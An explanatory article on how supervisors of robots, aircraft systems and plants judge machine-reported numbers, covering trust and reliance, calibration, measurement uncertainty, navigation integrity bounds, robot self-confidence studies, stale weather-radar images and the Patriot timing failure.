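# How human supervisors of autonomous systems judge the numbers those systems report

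## What a supervisor sees and has to decide

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person, the supervisor, sets its goals, monitors its progress and intervenes when necessary. Pilots of modern aircraft work this way, as do operators of power stations, chemical plants, drones, undersea vehicles and ground robots. Supervisors rely on numbers the machine reports, such as a position, a temperature or an arrival time, because they seldom see the events they are responsible for. They must decide whether to accept those numbers, check them or overrule them.

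The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with a manager who gives staff general instructions, which they turn into detailed actions before summarizing the results for the manager. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) used this analogy in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, and defined the term both strictly and broadly. Under the strict definition, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop itself by measuring the state of the process through sensors, acting on it through motors or valves, and measuring again. The broad definition also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or that expand a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The two can look the same to the supervisor,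 since in both cases she sees and acts only through the computer.

A simple example of a supervisor is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the door. She overrules the machine because of what she sees herself. Most supervisors can't see the task directly. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes military systems as a loop in which the operator uses displays and controls. These connect to a computer, which connects to the sensors and actuators (the parts that move things) that interact with the task.

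Cummings and colleagues give the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, and the controllers had no indication of it. They also had no instrument that showed the coolant level in the reactor core. They wrongly inferred from the level in another vessel, the pressurizer, that the core had enough coolant, and part of the core melted.

One more instrument might well have helped the controllers at Three Mile Island, but they also faced hundreds of alarms and warnings within a very short time, more than they could take in. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, a supervisor of a complex, partly independent system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even if she had them. Their ideal display therefore gives her all the information that a particular decision requires and no more.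 Designers usually choose what to leave out long before the decision comes up.

In one account, the supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: she plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result so that she can plan better. Reported quantities matter most in the middle of this cycle, because she monitors them and uses them to decide whether to intervene. The pressure to work from summaries grows with the number of machines, because one supervisor with one computer may serve many lower-level control systems at once.

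This picture suits well-defined tasks best. Chiou and Lee point out in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that it fits less well as AI systems become more capable and interactive. An arrival time at a known place is about as well defined as a reported quantity can be, yet it still raises most of the difficulties.

### Three robots and one checkpoint

A commander (a supervisor in charge of several robots) has three ground robots that must reach a checkpoint within 15 minutes. She cannot see them, but her screen shows a map with a symbol for each robot, and each symbol is labeled "arrival in 12 minutes".

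There appear to be three minutes to spare. The commander can accept the reports and turn to other work, which does no harm unless a robot is late. She can check one report, perhaps by opening a camera picture or asking for a fresh position, but this takes her attention from the other two robots. Or she can override a robot by changing its route or driving it by hand, but this may delay a robot that would have arrived in time.

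The 12-minute arrival time is a reported quantity, a number that the machine presents as a fact or a forecast. The symbol's position on the map is another. The arrival time is more open to error because it depends on a starting position and on assumptions about the route and speed. The line on the screen shows none of this. It leaves out at least four things that the commander would want to know.

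A supervisor has to consider when the robot computed the number. A screen may refresh every second and still show a figure based on a position several minutes old. Data age is the time since the measurement, not the time since the display refreshed. If the robot has stopped at a ditch since its last message got through, the number on the screen was computed for a trip that is no longer under way.

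The line also doesn't show what data it is based on, so the commander can read the same words from three robots that produced them in different ways. One robot may have a good satellite position and a current map. Another may have lost the satellite signal and be estimating its position from how far its wheels have turned. The third may simply be dividing the remaining distance by a planned speed.

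The commander also needs to know how far off the number could be. "12 minutes" could mean "between 11 and 13" or "between 8 and 25", and only the first range would leave little doubt about meeting a 15-minute deadline. A machine's stated uncertainty is what it reports about how far its number may be wrong, whether as a range, a probability or a word. This machine reports none, so the commander can't judge whether a three-minute margin is enough.

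Finally, the forecast depends on conditions it may not state, such as firm ground, an open gate on the route, and no robot having to stop to let another pass. The commander may have information about those conditions that the robot lacks, for instance that it rained in the valley an hour ago, but she can use it only if she knows that the forecast assumed firm ground.

### Accuracy, calibration and the case at hand

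The reliability of a report is how often and how closely the reported quantity matches the truth under the conditions at hand. Two properties that people readily run together bear on it. Accuracy is a matter of distance between the number and the event: a robot that forecast 12 minutes and took 14 was wrong by two. Calibration is a matter of stated probabilities, and it means that they agree with observed frequencies. Of the events to which a machine gives 90%, about 90% should happen. In symbols, for every probability *p* that the machine states,

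P(event happens | stated probability is *p*) = *p*.

A supervisor can tell from a single journey that a predicted arrival time was inaccurate, but needs a run of journeys to tell that a 90% probability of arriving on time was badly calibrated. A 90% probability implies one late arrival in ten, so a single late arrival is consistent with it.

A machine can be accurate or well calibrated without being both. A robot might predict arrival times that are nearly always within a minute of the truth, but attach 99% to ranges that contain the true time on only 80% of journeys. Its forecasts are accurate, but its probabilities are badly calibrated. If 70% of all journeys in an area end on time, and a robot gives every journey it makes there a 70% chance of being on time, its calibration is perfect, but its forecasts don't help the commander identify which journeys will end late.

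A good average can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the records show that 90 of 100 earlier journeys ended within three minutes of the forecast, including 78 of the 80 on dry road but only 12 of the 20 over wet ground. The overall figure of 90% is correct, but the commander should give a new forecast a 97.5% chance of being that accurate if the robot is on dry road, and 60% if it is on wet ground. She has to judge the report in front of her, so the average is only a starting point.

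Researchers face the same difficulty when they study supervisors. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied how lay people judge an explainable AI system that classifies skin lesions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, they observe that much of the literature measures trust as a global attitude to a system. But whether a person's judgement fits what the system can do depends on the concrete case, so a single overall rating is a poor way to measure it.

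### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a report from relying on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. A supervisor relies on a report when she acts on it without checking or replacing it.

Earlier writers had variously treated trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or a state of vulnerability. Lee and See organise these definitions with a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Trust is in the middle of that chain, and factors such as workload, the supervisor's confidence in her own skill, the time available and the effort of switching the automation on can break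 its link to behaviour. The commander may doubt the 12-minute figure but act on it because she has no time to check, or trust it but check anyway because her orders require it. A log of her actions is therefore weak evidence of whether she trusts the figure, and her answers to a questionnaire about trust are a weak guide to what she will do.

Sheridan and Hennessy noted that operators judge both a system's performance and its "reports on its own performance". These judgements can differ, since a robot may drive well but forecast badly. A slow robot that forecasts well is in some ways easier to supervise, because if it is going to be late, the commander learns of it while she can still do something. Sheridan and Hennessy added that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, whether or not that perception is accurate. An operator who does not perceive that a system is sound may spend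 a good deal of time checking its lower-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job herself.

### Misuse, disuse and appropriate trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its basic list of failures: misuse, disuse and abuse. They define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which for reports means acting on those the supervisor should have checked or rejected. It can involve poor monitoring or biased decisions, including automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. Disuse is under-reliance, when the supervisor rejects or ignores reports she should have used. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. If robots seldom get stuck, an alarm sensitive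 enough to catch every stuck robot will sound mostly for robots that are moving, and the commander will learn to ignore it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the people who must work with the result, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers bear part of the responsibility for a supervisor's error.

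Lee and See restated the problem in 2004 as one of appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. They picture a graph with the machine's capability along one axis and the person's trust along the other. On the diagonal the two agree. Above it lies overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it distrust, which may lead to disuse. Agreement in general is not sufficient on their account. Trust also needs resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and it needs specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and follows changes in the situation. A commander whose trust is specific might accept a robot's position while doubting its arrival time, and doubt the arrival time more once the robot leaves the road. To reach such a judgement she needs to know what the automation has done so far, how it works and what its designers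 built it for, and a bare "12 minutes" supplies next to none of that. (They use the word calibration for the fit between trust and capability. "Appropriate trust" is the safer name, since it avoids confusion with the calibration of stated probabilities.)

Ventura and colleagues still define misuse as over-reliance and disuse as under-reliance. Lee and See acknowledge that these terms simplify, because reliance is seldom all or nothing. A commander may accept a forecast and still glance at the camera every other minute. A harder problem is that both terms require a standard for which reports deserved acceptance. Suppose the commander accepts a forecast for a dry road, of a kind that has held 78 times in 80, and the robot then breaks an axle. On that record, she was unlucky rather than over-reliant. If she instead accepts a forecast for wet ground without considering the terrain, she has relied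 on it too much, even if the robot arrives on time. Assessing her reliance therefore requires asking what she should have concluded from the information she had, because the outcome of one case cannot separate good judgement from bad.

### From the machine to the action

A robot's sensors measure quantities such as wheel turns or the delay of a satellite signal. Software uses these measurements to estimate the robot's position, then uses the position, a map and an assumed speed to estimate its arrival time. The software may also compute a range of error. A radio link then sends the result to the commander's computer, but it sometimes arrives late or not at all.

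The computer shows the number on a display. A display's transparency is the extent to which it shows what the system is doing, why, what the system predicts will happen, and how uncertain that prediction is. Even when the robot has computed a range of error, the display may omit it because the designer thought a single figure would be easier to read.

Once the number is displayed, the commander's response follows the diagram at the centre of Lee and See's review. She reads the number and forms a belief about the robot. That belief affects her trust, as do her earlier experience and what colleagues have told her about these machines. Her trust shapes whether she intends to leave the robot alone or look more closely, and she acts on that intention if time and workload allow. The diagram is a loop because her actions affect the robot, and the robot's next report gives her new grounds for belief.

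## Where the number and its stated uncertainty come from

A robot that has lost its satellite signal can estimate how far it has gone by counting wheel turns. Suppose its wheels have a circumference of 2.00 m and have turned 500 times. If they never slipped, the robot would have covered 1,000 m. But wheels slip on gravel, and in earlier trials this reduced the distance by about 2%, so the software computes 500 × 2.00 × 0.98 = 980 m.

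Measurement scientists call such a formula a measurement model. It links the quantity of interest to inputs about which something is known. Their standard reference is the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2023), published by a joint committee of international scientific and standards organisations. The *Guide* treats measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. To quantify that doubt, the robot's engineers need the model, an estimate of each input, and its standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. They also need to know whether errors in different inputs are correlated. Some of these figures come from statistics, such as the variation in slip when the robot drives thirty times over a measured kilometre. Others come from sources such as the tyre maker's data sheet.

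Say the standard uncertainty is 0.01 m for the circumference and 1.2 percentage points for the slip. Over 500 turns, an error of 0.01 m in the circumference shifts the distance by about 5 m, and an error of 1.2 points in the slip shifts it by 12 m. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

standard uncertainty of the distance = √(5² + 12²) = 13 m.

To turn the standard uncertainty into a range, the software multiplies it by a coverage factor. A factor of 2 covers about 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve), so the robot can report 980 m with a 95% range from 954 m to 1,006 m. For models too irregular for this shortcut, JCGM describes a simulation in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for the inputs, runs each set through the model and reads the range off the results.

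The international vocabulary of measurement, which the laboratory accreditation body IAS (2022) reproduces, defines a coverage interval as one that contains the true value with a stated probability, "based on the information available". A 95% range therefore means that, if the model and its inputs are right, about 95 of every 100 such ranges will contain the true value. It doesn't show how far the other five will be from the true value. It also assumes that the model includes every important source of error, that the engineers got the size of each error right and allowed for correlated errors, and that the errors roughly follow a bell curve.

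### How a range fails when the arithmetic is right

Suppose the robot now leaves the gravel for mud, and its wheels slip by 10%. After 500 turns it has covered 900 m, but its software still computes 980 m, with a range from 954 m to 1,006 m. The arithmetic is correct, but the engineers measured slip on gravel, so their 1.2 points apply only there. The true distance is about six standard uncertainties from the estimate. Under the bell curve, an error that large would practically never happen.

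A wrong error model can make the stated uncertainty too small even in familiar conditions. Near a tall building, satellite signals bounce off the walls and push the computed position to one side. Suppose the software treats each reading as scattered at random around the true position, with a standard uncertainty of 5 m, and averages 100 readings. It will compute a standard uncertainty of 5/√100 = 0.5 m for the average and a 95% range of about 1 m either way. If the reflections push every reading 8 m to the east, the average will also be 8 m too far east, and taking more readings will narrow the range without reducing that error.

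Extra sensors help less than one might expect if they share a fault. For the average of *n* sensors, each with standard uncertainty *σ* and with a correlation *ρ* between the errors of any two,

standard uncertainty of the average = *σ* √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*].

Combining readings from four sensors, each with an uncertainty of 10 m, gives an uncertainty of 5 m if their errors are independent (correlation *ρ* = 0). The result is 7.9 m if *ρ* = 0.5, and 10 m, no better than a single sensor, if they all make the same error. Software that assumes independence will report 5 m in all three cases. JCGM warns against ignoring such correlations without good reason. A commander should likewise bear in mind that three robots that agree on where a gate is may all be using the same outdated map.

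Some reported probabilities have no error model behind them. Image-recognition software might give a score of 0.93 that a gate is open. The score lies between 0 and 1 because the designers scaled it that way, and it may only rank images by how likely the gate is to be open. To find out whether gates that score 0.93 are open 93% of the time, someone has to compare the scores with real gates. The same is true of the confidence that language models state in words.

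### Checking a 90% range against past missions

Suppose a robot has attached a 90% range to one of its forecasts on each of 50 missions, and the true value fell inside the range on 41 of them. That is 82%, where a well-calibrated robot would average 90%, or 45 missions. To see whether the shortfall could be bad luck, take the ranges to be true 90% ranges and the missions to be independent. The number of ranges that hold, *X*, then follows a binomial distribution, and

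P(*X* ≤ 41) = Σ (from *k* = 0 to 41) C(50, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(50 − *k*) ≈ 0.058,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* missions out of 50. A record this poor or poorer would turn up about 6% of the time even if nothing were wrong with the ranges. (This is not a 6% chance that the ranges are sound, which would also depend on what the supervisor had reason to think beforehand.)

Fifty missions are therefore too few to settle the matter. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 91%. It does give some ground for suspicion, because exactly 41 successes are about four times as probable if the ranges hold 80% of the time as if they hold 90% of the time. With 164 successes in 200 missions, also 82%, luck would be a poor explanation, because so few successes would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the ranges held 90% of the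 time.

The calculation assumes that missions are independent and reasonably alike. If all nine failures happened in one wet week, they may amount to a single piece of evidence about wet ground. A pass would show only that the ranges are well calibrated. They could still be unhelpful, like the estimates from the robot that gave every journey a 70% chance.

### Error bounds in aircraft navigation

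Counting past cases is an impractical way to establish a bound that may fail only once in several million uses. Aircraft that land by satellite navigation need such a bound. For approaches with vertical guidance, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allows a probability of 2 in 10 million per approach that the position is dangerously wrong and the crew gets no timely warning. Demonstrating that rate by counting, with 95% confidence, would take about 15 million approaches without a failure.

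ICAO's word for what is at stake is integrity, which ESA, the European Space Agency, quotes as a measure of the trust that users can place in the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time. In Europe, a service called EGNOS supplies it for the American GPS satellites. Ground stations receive the GPS signals and compute corrections, along with bounds on the errors that remain. Satellites in geostationary orbit relay all this to the aircraft, whose receiver computes its position and a bound on its own error. EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the EU's space programme agency, sets out the terms:

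- The horizontal protection level is the radius of a circle around the true position that, with the required confidence, contains the position the receiver indicates. A vertical protection level does the same for height.
- The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate without an alert.
- The time to alert is the longest time that may pass between the moment the system goes out of tolerance, which means that the error exceeds the protection level, and the moment the equipment announces it.

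The limits tighten as the aircraft gets closer to the ground. These are ICAO's requirements, as EUSPA lists them:

| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route over oceans | 7.4 km | none | 5 minutes |
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | none | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 m to 10 m | 6 seconds |

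The receiver can't measure its actual error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. On an approach with a horizontal limit of 40 m, a protection level of 25 m allows the crew to continue. A protection level of 55 m makes the service unavailable, even if the position is only 2 m off. The dangerous case is an error of 60 m with a protection level of 25 m, because the receiver then indicates that the position is sound and the crew has no reason to doubt it.

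A protection level is much more demanding than a 95% range. The committed horizontal accuracy of EGNOS is 3 m, 95% of the time, within its main service area, yet the alert limit for the approach is 40 m. EUSPA describes the protection level as a conservative estimate, typically at a confidence level of 10⁻⁷, based on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. On such a curve, 95% of errors fall within about 2 standard deviations, and all but one in ten million within about 5.3. Few errors that large are ever observed, so the bound depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on engineers deliberately overstating the spread.

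EGNOS's model has also failed during solar storms. To correct for the delay that signals suffer in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, EGNOS treats this layer as a flat sheet without height, but during storms the height matters. In February 2014, storms pushed protection levels above the alert limits in parts of northern Europe, and over February and March the worst-hit areas had the service only about 94% of the time, against a requirement of 99%. EUSPA, judging its own programme, found no case in which the error passed the alert limit without a timely alert. By its account, the bound failed in the right way, because the stated uncertainty grew as conditions worsened and pilots lost the service instead of getting false assurance.

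The agency's maps of where pilots can expect the service are less cautious. To draw them, its engineers discarded days of unusually strong geomagnetic activity, so a pilot on such a day may find the service worse than the map suggests. (A later version of the document, 3.6, has new maps, according to Inside GNSS's *EGNOS Safety of Life Updates*.)

A commander of ground robots can't apply these bounds directly. They assume a certified receiver and a clear view of the sky down to 5 degrees above the horizon, which a robot among trees or buildings doesn't have. She would also need somebody to decide how much error is acceptable for her task, as ICAO has done for each phase of flight.

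### How a robot can estimate its own chance of success

A commander cannot tell from a good position estimate whether the robot will complete its mission. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for judging this, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, in which the robot's software assesses its fitness for a task against a standard that a person sets.

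The method has five factors. Alignment with user intent is whether the software has turned the supervisor's wishes into the right goals. Model and data validity is how well the robot's model of the world fits what its sensors record. Solver quality is whether the planning software, which nearly always has to approximate, produces a good enough plan. Outcome assessment is how favourable the likely results are, since even the best plan for a bad road may fail. Historical performance draws on similar earlier missions. Israelsen and colleagues have worked out how to compute only two factors, outcome assessment and solver quality.

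Their running example is a driverless truck that must deliver doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The planning software gives each result a reward: +1,000 for reaching the goal, −1,000 for capture, and −100 for every time step on the way. To assess the outcome, the software simulates the mission many times, 10,000 in one example, and adds up the rewards of each run. A person sets *z\**, the lowest total that would be acceptable. The software then computes *G*, the average amount by which runs exceed *z\** (counting runs below it as zero), and *L*, the average amount by which they fall short (counting runs above it as zero). In its simplest form, the score is

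outcome assessment = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*),

which runs from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when every run exceeds the standard. With *z\** at zero, the truck breaks even if it reaches the goal in ten steps without capture. In one simulated network the truck followed the best possible plan, but the gang still caught it slightly more often than not, and the score came out negative. A low score can therefore reflect a hard task and not a poor robot.

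The score depends on the sizes of the possible gains and losses as well as their chances, so it isn't a probability of success. Israelsen and colleagues give the case of a mission with an even chance of ending 25 points above the standard or 5 points below it. Here *G* is 12.5 and *L* is 2.5, so the score is 10/15, or about 0.67, for a mission that fails half the time. A mission that is likely to succeed can also have a negative score. With a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 20, *G* is 0.9 and *L* is 2, so the score is −0.38. A supervisor who cares about the size of a loss may well want the score to work this way. If a mission simply succeeds or fails, the software can use the two probabilities in place of *G* and *L*, and the score becomes 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of success.

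The simulations run inside the robot's own model. If the simulated gang is slower than the real one, 10,000 runs will produce a precise score that is far too high. McGinley and Ahmed acknowledge in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* that the outcome score assumes complete confidence in the other four factors. That is a large assumption, because nobody can yet compute three of them, including model validity, the factor that would reveal that the simulated gang is too slow.

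Solver quality fills part of the gap. The truck's computer may have time only for a rough plan, while a slower planner that the engineers trust would find a better one. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes how the software can train a model to predict the rewards the trusted planner would earn on a new task, then compare them with the onboard planner's simulated rewards. This gives the commander some idea of how much reward is lost by using the rough plan, but the comparison still relies on the same model of the world.

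### What people did with these scores

McGinley and Ahmed summarise a study by their own research group in which 255 paid online participants supervised the delivery truck. In each of 30 missions, participants chose whether to send the truck or hold it back. A successful delivery earned 1 point, a capture lost 1 point, and holding the truck back lost a quarter of a point. If the chance of success is *p*, sending the truck earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is better than holding it back whenever *p* is above 37.5%. Participants who sent the truck only when the odds were better than even would therefore have scored lower on average than they could have.

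Some participants saw the outcome score, some the solver score, some both and some neither, with scores shown on a rating scale. Seeing either score, or both, had a strong positive effect on points and a weaker positive effect on reported trust. The researchers had also expected faster decisions, but the effect on decision time was negligible. So the reports mainly helped people choose which missions to send.

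The second study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, debris that threw the robot off course, and craters that ended the mission. Unlike participants in the first study, they could drive the robot themselves, as well as let it drive or abort. They lost bonus points for failing, for aborting and for each move they made by hand. Before some missions, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, these reports came from an outcome assessment based on 100 simulations, and for another, the researchers picked them at random. Separately, some participants got a robot that drove well and others got one that often moved at random.

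With informed reports, participants failed significantly less often than with no reports. They also aborted more often, so part of the gain may have come from giving up on hard missions, which is sometimes the right decision. The statistical test treats 904 missions by at most 155 people as independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is. Participants trusted the robot that drove well far more than the one that drove badly, but informed reports raised trust only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. These results suggest that what people see a robot do affects their trust more than what it reports about itself.

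Participants' behaviour still followed the reports closely. Conlon and colleagues measured the share of control as the robot's moves minus the participant's moves, divided by total moves, so +1 means the robot made every move and −1 means the participant did. Participants drove more themselves when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and left more of the driving to the robot when it reported "good" or "very good" confidence.

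But participants tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate. A randomly chosen "very good" carries no information about the mission, yet they gave it weight when they decided who should drive. They were over-relying on the stated uncertainty itself, so a badly calibrated confidence report can do more harm than no report. The robot in this study made its assessment before it set off, and Conlon and colleagues warn that on longer or more complex missions even a sound assessment can quickly become outdated.

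## How old the reported data are

A position report can be exact when the robot makes it and badly wrong by the time the commander reads it. The stated uncertainty doesn't cover this error, because it applies only to the position at the moment of measurement. To allow for what has happened since, the commander needs the data age, but a display can easily show her some other time instead.

Each symbol on the commander's map results from at least four events, and a display could measure the data's age from any of them. Suppose she looks at her screen at 10:00:25.

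| Event | Clock time | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|
| The robot measures its position | 10:00:00 | 25 s |
| The software finishes its calculation | 10:00:04 | 21 s |
| The message arrives | 10:00:20 | 5 s |
| The screen redraws | 10:00:25 | 0 s |

If a measurement is already 20 seconds old when its message arrives, the data age 5 seconds later is 25 seconds. A computer that starts counting when the message arrives, however, will display "updated 5 s ago", which is true of the message but not of the measurement.

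The robot drives at up to 1.5 m/s. A commander who takes the label at face value will expect it to be within 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 m of the marker, when it may be 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 m away. In general,

greatest distance from the marker = top speed × data age + error of the original measurement.

If the measurement could have been off by 10 m, the robot may be as far as 47.5 m from the marker. It may also be right beside the marker, if it stopped just after the measurement. The same 25-second delay would hardly matter for a battery level, which changes slowly.

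The displayed age of the data can fall further behind the true age without any sign on the screen. If a robot loses its satellite signal, its software may keep sending the last good position once a second. Each message resets the counter, so the display reads "updated 1 s ago" for a position that may be ten minutes old. Engineers can prevent this by timestamping each measurement at the sensor and passing the timestamp on unchanged.

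### Weather radar in the cockpit

Pilots in the United States can receive images in flight from NEXRAD, the national network of weather radars. A service provider combines data from many ground radars into one image, called a mosaic, and sends it to the aircraft by satellite or through a broadcast service called FIS-B. The cockpit display shows an age beside the image.

The US accident investigation board (NTSB, 2012) warned pilots in safety alert SA-017 that the age displayed with a weather radar mosaic is the time since the provider created the mosaic. The weather shown is always older, because a radar needs several minutes to complete a scan, the data take time to reach the provider, and the provider builds mosaics only at intervals. A new mosaic may also contain nothing new from a particular radar. The oldest data could exceed the displayed age by 15 to 20 minutes in extreme cases, which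 the board did not believe to be typical.

Data within a single weather mosaic can vary in age, so no single age describes the whole image well. Bass, Maciejewski and Reeves, in *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age Differences and Impacts on Aviation*, mapped the age of the data across mosaics from one afternoon in December 2017. In one image, the data were 3 to 4 minutes old over central Louisiana and more than 13 minutes old near the point where Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas meet. They distinguish data age from product latency, which is the time between the stamp on a product and its use. They think users generally understand product latency.

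A map of several robots also combines positions of different ages. Two robots might be driving along a track at 1.5 m/s, with the second 30 m behind the first. If the leader's position is 25 seconds old and the follower's is 2 seconds old, the leader's symbol lags 37.5 m behind it and the follower's lags 3 m. The map then shows the follower 4.5 m in front of the leader.

One of the two fatal accidents the alert describes happened in March 2010 near Brownsville, Tennessee, when a helicopter pilot was trying to get back to base ahead of a storm. About halfway through the flight, the display received an image labelled as about 1 minute old, which showed severe weather about 7 miles from the base. But the data were about 5 minutes old, and the weather was already crossing the base. The age of the image may have misled the pilot, but the probable cause quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN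 Wikibase Occurrence # 73596* (2010) is the decision to attempt the flight into approaching bad weather, and it does not mention the display.

The second accident is more closely linked to the display. In December 2011, a small Piper aircraft broke up in a rain shower near Bryan, Texas, killing the pilot and four passengers. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* compared the satellite images with the original radar scans. At about the time of the accident, the indicator should have read one minute, but the data were 8 minutes and 22 seconds old. The display would have shown the line of showers a mile east of the aircraft's path when the aircraft was in very heavy rain. Forecasters had warned of a line of storms to the west moving at 45 knots, fast enough to cover more than 6 nautical miles in 8 minutes and 22 seconds. New rain was also forming, which the pilot could not have located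 by mentally shifting the old image.

The investigators had no recording of the display, so they reconstructed what it would have shown. They named the encounter with severe weather as the main cause and the pilot's reliance on outdated weather information as a contributing factor. The display's manual had warned against using the images to fly through hazardous weather, because they were not real-time.

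A writer in Air Facts Journal objected that aviation educators had explained the difference between the age of the picture and the age of the weather long before the alert, and cited a text from 2003. The board had acknowledged that pilots' guides discussed the delay in general, but complained that it had found none that detailed how large the gap could be. A pilot who knows only that the picture is slightly old can't tell whether a storm shown 5 miles away is still that far away.

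Accidents continued after the warnings improved. According to Aviation Week, a Piper Malibu pilot near Bishop, Georgia, in March 2020 aimed for a gap that a weather image showed in a line of storms. The image could have been 10 minutes old or older, and the line was moving east at 25 knots, so it could have moved more than 4 nautical miles in that time. The gap was no longer there, and all three people aboard died. The official finding, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, again lists reliance on outdated weather information as a contributing factor. Most pilots presumably knew of the delay by then, so knowing about it is evidently not enough when a sharp image seems to show a way through.

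### How to show the age

Part of the difficulty is that many weather products give the time of the image in UTC, aviation's standard time, so a pilot has to subtract it from the current time to get the image's age. Researchers compared this format with two others by having 21 university students choose the more recent image from pairs of radar images. In the "direct age" format, each image had a label such as "-3 mins". In the clock format, a clock face showed the time of observation and the current time, with the area between the two minute hands shaded red. In the UTC format, participants saw both times in digits and had to subtract.

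| Format | Correct choices | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct age | 93% | 2.0 s |
| Clock | 75% | 2.6 s |
| UTC | 74% | 3.4 s |

For images 20 to 29 minutes old, accuracy with the clock fell to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. There is therefore a fairly strong case that printing the age as a number makes it easier to read correctly. But the participants were not flying, and they never had to decide what an age meant for a route. The format also would not have helped at Bryan, because the display there already gave the age directly and in an easily read form, but counted it from the wrong event.

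Pilots also struggle to account for the age of data, even when they know it. In *Effects of delayed weather radar images on pilots' spatial awareness*, Hua, Ling and Thomas (2022) tested 31 student pilots and flight instructors. Each image showed its age as a number and the storm's motion as either an animation or an arrow with a speed. Participants marked where they thought a point on the storm was now. They tended to place slow storms too far along and fast storms not far enough. The second error is more dangerous if the storm is approaching. On average, they missed the true position by about 7 nautical miles when the images were 5 or 10 minutes old, and by about 11 when they were 20 minutes old.

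In an earlier study, pilots knew at the start that their images were 7 to 14 minutes old, but they generally said afterwards that they had soon begun to treat them as current. A commander with three robots has at least as much to distract her, so it would make sense for her display to calculate how far each robot could have moved since its last measurement and draw a circle of that radius around its marker. For a robot whose position is 25 seconds old, the radius would be 37.5 m, and it would keep growing until a new measurement arrived.

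### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Even if a display counts data age from the right event, the age it shows will be wrong if the robot's clock and the commander's clock disagree. The commander's computer calculates the age by subtracting the time of measurement from the current time. If the robot's clock is 20 seconds fast, a measurement made 25 seconds ago will appear to be 5 seconds old. A much smaller disagreement between the clocks can be disastrous at high speed.

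On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. An Army battery of Patriot air defence missiles was protecting the nearby air base but did not try to intercept the Scud. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time in its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

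The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, a number that has no exact binary form, much as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers (the small stores it calculates with) held only 24 bits, so the software cut the binary digits short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was

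0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰),

which is too small by about one part in a million. The resulting error grows with the time since the computer last started. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it comes to 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds.

After a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then processes only signals from that area, called the range gate. An error in time puts the gate in the wrong place. GAO gives a shift of 687 m after 100 hours, which implies a missile moving at about 2,000 m/s. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO's text gives for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 m.

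Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Army's Patriot project office had received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifting by 20% after 8 hours of continuous operation. Project officials told GAO that the system can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The shift is proportional to running time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

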